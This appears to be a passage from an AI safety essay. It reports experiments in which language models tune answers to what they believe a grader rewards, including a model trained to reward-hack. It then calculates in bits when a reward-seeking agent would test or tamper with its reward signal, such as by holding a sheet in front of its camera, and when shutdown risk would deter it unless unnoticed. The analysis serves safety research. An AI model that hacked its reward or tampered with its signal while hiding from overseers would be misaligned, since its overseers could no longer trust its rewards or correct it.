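If the first copy used comprehensions 90 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, the gap would be 70 points. Setting the grader against another authority matters because a model might otherwise write comprehensions only to please the user, or because the documents had reminded it of them.

The mean gap was 86 points in a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack, and 33 points in the unmodified model. The gap also tended to grow across checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, while the gaps between other authorities stayed comparatively flat and near zero. On two honesty tests, the late checkpoint's behaviour also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

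The experiments show that beliefs about a grader influence behaviour, but they do not identify a register. A model that cared about this run's score would have the same reason to write comprehensions as one that cared about the scores of all its instances. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asks for a random odd number, a stray block of text describes a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4. The example gives no sign that the model had a particular memory cell in mind.

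A variant of the method could separate the readings by teaching a model that one answer raises its own score on this run and the opposite answer raises the scores of later instances. This would test whether the model gives weight to scores beyond the current run. Another variant could pit the scores of the model's own instances against those of unrelated models, to test whether it gives weight to any reward register, regardless of which model it belongs to.

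## How much a gap in bits matters once evidence can arrive

The register's address affects only the prior odds, whichever register the signal hypothesis refers to. Suppose the address makes the signal hypothesis 30 bits longer than the world-state hypothesis. The agent then starts out favouring the world-state hypothesis by about a billion to 1, and these odds stay the same for as long as the equipment reports faithfully.

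A lead of 1 bit would last just as long as a lead of 30 bits. For an agent that plans with its single most probable model, as BoMAI does, it would also lead to the same plans. The other 29 bits start to matter when something such as an experiment by the agent or a fault in the equipment separates the two hypotheses.

### A sheet of paper in front of the camera

The experiment Cohen describes on Hear This Idea works like the card in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.43 and the agent holds up a sheet of paper reading 0.90, it receives a reward of 0.90, as the signal hypothesis predicts, and its past rewards no longer all match the box. In their article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter say that the agent would then maximise the number it expects its camera to see.

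An interviewer asked where the reward had been coming from before the test. Cohen answered that we should call both hypotheses equally correct if the agent never interrupts the channel.

The effect of one sheet depends on how much error the world-state hypothesis allows. If it allows none, it gave the observed reward a probability of zero, so one sheet rules it out regardless of its prior lead. Suppose instead that it allows a 1 per cent chance of a misreading, spread evenly over the 100 other numbers between 0.00 and 1.00. It then gives 0.90 a probability of 1 in 10,000, so it loses about 13.3 bits with each sheet. Three sheets outweigh a 30-bit lead, and eleven outweigh the 141 bits of the register's full address.

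The camera, the wire and the register all carry 0.90, so the sheet does not show which version of the signal hypothesis is correct. The bits that specify a location still matter for choosing among these versions.

### When a test is worth its cost

Two of the six assumptions that Cohen and colleagues make about advanced agents bear on whether the agent would run such a test. The second is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information, and the fourth is that experimenting requires fairly little sacrifice. Cohen gives the example of an agent that should not test because it thinks one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. He thinks an agent should run the test if the hypotheses are comparably plausible, the test requires little sacrifice and the agent will be acting for a long time.

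Let $p$ be the probability of the signal hypothesis, $g$ the reward per step that the agent would gain by controlling the signal, $T$ the number of steps it cares about, and $c$ the cost of the test. Testing pays if

$$p\,g\,T>c$$

With a 30-bit gap, $p$ is about $2^{-30}$. If control of the signal would add 0.1 per step and the test costs 1 unit of reward, then

$$T>10\times2^{30}\approx1.07\times10^{10}$$

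At one step a second, this is about 340 years. For an agent that cares about only five steps, the test is never worth running, even if the agent were certain of the signal hypothesis, because control of the signal could add at most 0.5.

Equivalently, the agent won't run the test if the gap exceeds about $\log_2(gT/c)$ bits. Doubling the horizon therefore raises this threshold by one bit. An agent that plans for a century at one step a second would run the test if the gap were below about 28 bits. For an agent that plans for a million years, a period Cohen mentions, the threshold is about 41 bits.

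This calculation ignores discounting and any other benefits of testing. If each reward counts 1 per cent less than the one before it, the future is worth only 100 steps of undiscounted reward, and a gap of 4 bits is enough to prevent the test. Other benefits make the test more likely. Blocking the camera might teach the agent something about its lens that helps it predict images, and it would learn this whichever hypothesis was correct. If that knowledge is worth more than what the agent loses by testing, the agent will run the test however large the gap is.

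The figures for how much reward the test gives up and how much it could gain are just as uncertain. Cohen thinks a brilliant agent can usually find experiments that give up little reward, so he considers the fourth assumption very likely to hold. If the test gave up 0.001 units of reward instead of 1, the break-even horizon would fall from 340 years to about four months. The range of possible rewards matters too. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents such as AIXI, includes a grid with a tile that lets the agent alter its sensors so that every reward reads as roughly $10^{16}$. Even at odds of a billion to 1 against, that reward has an expected value of about nine million units per step, so the expected gain from a single step would justify the test. This can't happen if rewards are limited to between 0 and 1.

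A test might also get the agent shut down. Cohen expects people to turn off an agent that visibly tries to control its camera without first having taken over the world. Suppose a test carries a 1 per cent risk of shutdown, and the agent otherwise expects a reward of 0.43 per step. The expected loss is $0.0043\,T$. The gain is also proportional to $T$, so the horizon cancels out, and testing is worthwhile only if the signal hypothesis has a probability above 4.3 per cent. A gap of 5 bits would deter even an agent that plans for a million years, unless it found a way to test without being noticed.

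Short horizons make the fourth assumption fail because an experiment takes up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. But designers cannot always rely on the horizon they set. Cohen considers an agent that maximises reward over the next hour and could break the clock in an hour and a half. He says that if the agent can stop the signal that ends the hour, designers should ask how long it would take to break the clock.

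### Agents that do not weigh tests this way

Cohen says that the assumption about rational planning doesn't have to hold, and that he has designed an agent that violates it. He also describes a pessimistic agent, which judges each course of action by the worst result that any reasonably plausible model predicts. If it considers enough models, one of them will predict a low reward for something as new as blocking the camera. When every option looks bad, the agent asks a human mentor to act for it.

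Some priors can keep an agent from testing its hypotheses. Under the "dogmatic" prior in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, the agent expects a reward of 0 forever if it ever departs from a certain policy. This can stop it from exploring at all as long as the policy's expected reward stays above some small threshold. If that policy leaves the camera alone, the agent won't test the two reward hypotheses during that time, whether the gap between them is 30 bits or zero.

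According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, added exploration such as Thompson sampling can alleviate this problem. A Thompson-sampling agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. With a 30-bit gap, it would pick the signal hypothesis about once in a billion draws, so at one draw a day the average wait would be nearly three million years.

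Exploring for information's sake doesn't avoid the gap either. BoMAI, the boxed agent that Cohen and colleagues designed, explores with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain. A test that settles an even question yields 1 bit. If the odds are a billion to 1, the same test has an expected yield of

$$2^{-30}\times(30+1.44)\approx3\times10^{-8}\text{ bits}$$

because it will almost certainly confirm what the agent already believes. If BoMAI explored with a probability equal to this number, it would do so about once in 34 million episodes. Even then, a human mentor chooses the actions in BoMAI's exploratory episodes and might never touch the equipment.

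### What an accident is worth

An agent that never runs a test can still learn from faults in its equipment. A short planning horizon does not prevent this. Cohen points out that an agent that cares only about the present episode can learn from all the earlier ones.

Suppose the world-state hypothesis allows a 1 per cent error rate. Sunlight falls on the lens, the software reads nothing, and the reward drops to 0. The signal hypothesis predicts this exactly, while the world-state hypothesis gives it a probability of 0.01. The error multiplies the odds by 100 in favour of the signal hypothesis, which is worth

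$$\log_2\frac{1}{0.01}\approx6.6\text{ bits}$$

Five such errors provide 33 bits of evidence, which turns odds of a billion to 1 for the world-state hypothesis into odds of about 9 to 1 against it. If errors can produce any of 100 wrong numbers, as with the sheet of paper, each error provides 13.3 bits, and three are enough to reverse the odds.

The steps without errors also count a little. The signal hypothesis predicts a correct reading with certainty and the world-state hypothesis gives it 99 per cent, so each one costs the world-state hypothesis another 0.0145 bits. If errors really do occur at a rate $e$, and the world-state hypothesis allows for exactly that rate, its average loss per step is

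$$e\log_2\frac1e+(1-e)\log_2\frac1{1-e}$$

At 1 per cent this is 0.081 bits, which uses up a 30-bit lead in about 371 steps.

These figures depend on what the agent can see. It must have some reason to think that the box did not show the number it received as reward. If it sees the box only through the faulty camera, a reward of 0.48 is consistent with the world-state hypothesis, because the box could have shown 0.48. The agent also needs to see what caused the error. If a register changes at random and nothing else reveals the change, the signal hypothesis cannot predict it either. That hypothesis must then include its own error rate, and if that rate is also 1 per cent, the error does not change the odds between the two hypotheses.

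Accidents also help distinguish versions of the signal hypothesis. If the camera has a clear view of 0.43 but the software reads it as 0.48, the reward contradicts the hypotheses about both the box and the camera, and only versions that refer to later parts of the chain still fit. Over time, faults at different stages favour the version that refers to the register at the end of the chain, even if the register's address is the longest.

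### What it costs to add a clause for errors

The simplest way to modify the world-state hypothesis to cover the errors is to allow a different error rate. Suppose there have been 5 errors in 1,000 steps. Allowing a rate of 1 per cent adds about 48 bits over the whole record, and allowing 10 per cent adds 168, because the higher rate makes every correct reading less probable. The best rate is 0.5 per cent, which still adds 45 bits. Listing the five steps at which errors occurred takes about 43 bits and doesn't help predict future errors.

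A clause that names the cause of the errors can do better. Suppose "when sunlight hits the lens, reward is 0" takes 25 bits and accounts for all five errors. The world-state hypothesis then keeps 5 bits of its 30-bit lead, and further errors of this kind don't reduce that lead. But if a loose cable starts to cause errors too, adding a second 25-bit clause to account for them would put the hypothesis 20 bits behind.

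A single general clause could say that reward is what the camera sees, unless the agent itself has blocked the camera, in which case reward is the number on the box. This clause fits every accident exactly and gives the agent no reason to tamper, but it contains the signal hypothesis and adds to it. If the exception takes 17 bits and locating the box takes 20, the clause is 37 bits longer than the signal hypothesis alone, and the prior odds against it are about 137 billion to 1. An agent left with these two candidates would be almost certain of the signal hypothesis. On the earlier figures, controlling the signal would be worth a loss of 1 unit to it after only about ten steps.

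### Flagging some rewards as invalid

Designers could instead try to lengthen the signal hypothesis. During training, they could hold up the sheet of paper and press the button that Cohen imagined on Hear This Idea to mark those rewards as invalid. Only the signal hypothesis would then need a clause about the button. If the concept of pressing takes 17 bits and picking out the button takes 3, each such complication would add 20 bits and multiply the break-even horizon for a test by about a million.

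Whether the signal hypothesis needs the extra clause depends on what the agent learns when someone presses the button. If the agent receives no reward at that step, the signal hypothesis can predict any number there without contradiction, as Cohen notes. One of those numbers is the one the camera records, so the hypothesis still fits without the clause. Flagging adds bits to the signal hypothesis only if the agent also learns that the number on the sheet was wrong. The signal hypothesis without the clause would then be false, but the world-state hypothesis would still fit because it never predicted that number.

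Using the button repeatedly would not help much either. Once the signal hypothesis has a clause about the button, that clause covers every later use, so a thousand flagged sheets add no more bits than one. To add more bits, the designers would need many different complications. A version of the signal hypothesis that refers to a register after the point where the button takes effect might avoid the clause.

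An interviewer objected that a button would not stop an agent capable of taking over the world. Cohen answered that the button was meant to obscure the process that supplies the reward, rather than to make tampering harder. He left it to others to investigate whether this approach is reasonable.

### Gaps, horizons and error rates

The table applies the same assumptions to four gap sizes. Controlling the signal adds 0.1 per step, a test subtracts 1 unit, and the agent can recognise every error and its cause. The last two columns give the average number of steps before errors eliminate the world-state hypothesis's lead.

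| Gap in bits | A test pays beyond | Steps at 1% errors | Steps at one error in a million |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10,250 steps | 124 | 470,000 |
| 20 | 10 million steps | 248 | 940,000 |
| 30 | 11 billion steps | 371 | 1.4 million |
| 141 | $2.8\times10^{43}$ steps | 1,745 | 6.6 million |

A gap of a few dozen bits strongly discourages deliberate tests, because each extra bit doubles the planning horizon at which a test becomes worthwhile. If the agent takes one step per second, 10 bits would deter it from testing if it plans an hour or two ahead, and 30 bits would deter it if it plans three centuries ahead. The full 141 bits would deter any agent with a realistic horizon, if the test has a real downside and no other benefits.

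The protection a gap gives against accidents grows only in proportion to its size. A camera that takes 30 readings a second, with one error per million readings, would close a 30-bit gap in about 13 hours and a 141-bit gap in about two and a half days. If the same equipment delivered one reward a day, the 30-bit gap would last about 3,800 years. Designers who start with a 30-bit gap and a 1 per cent error rate would gain more from better equipment than from a longer address. Cutting the error rate to 0.1 per cent would make the gap last about seven times as long, while adding 10 bits would make it last only a third longer.
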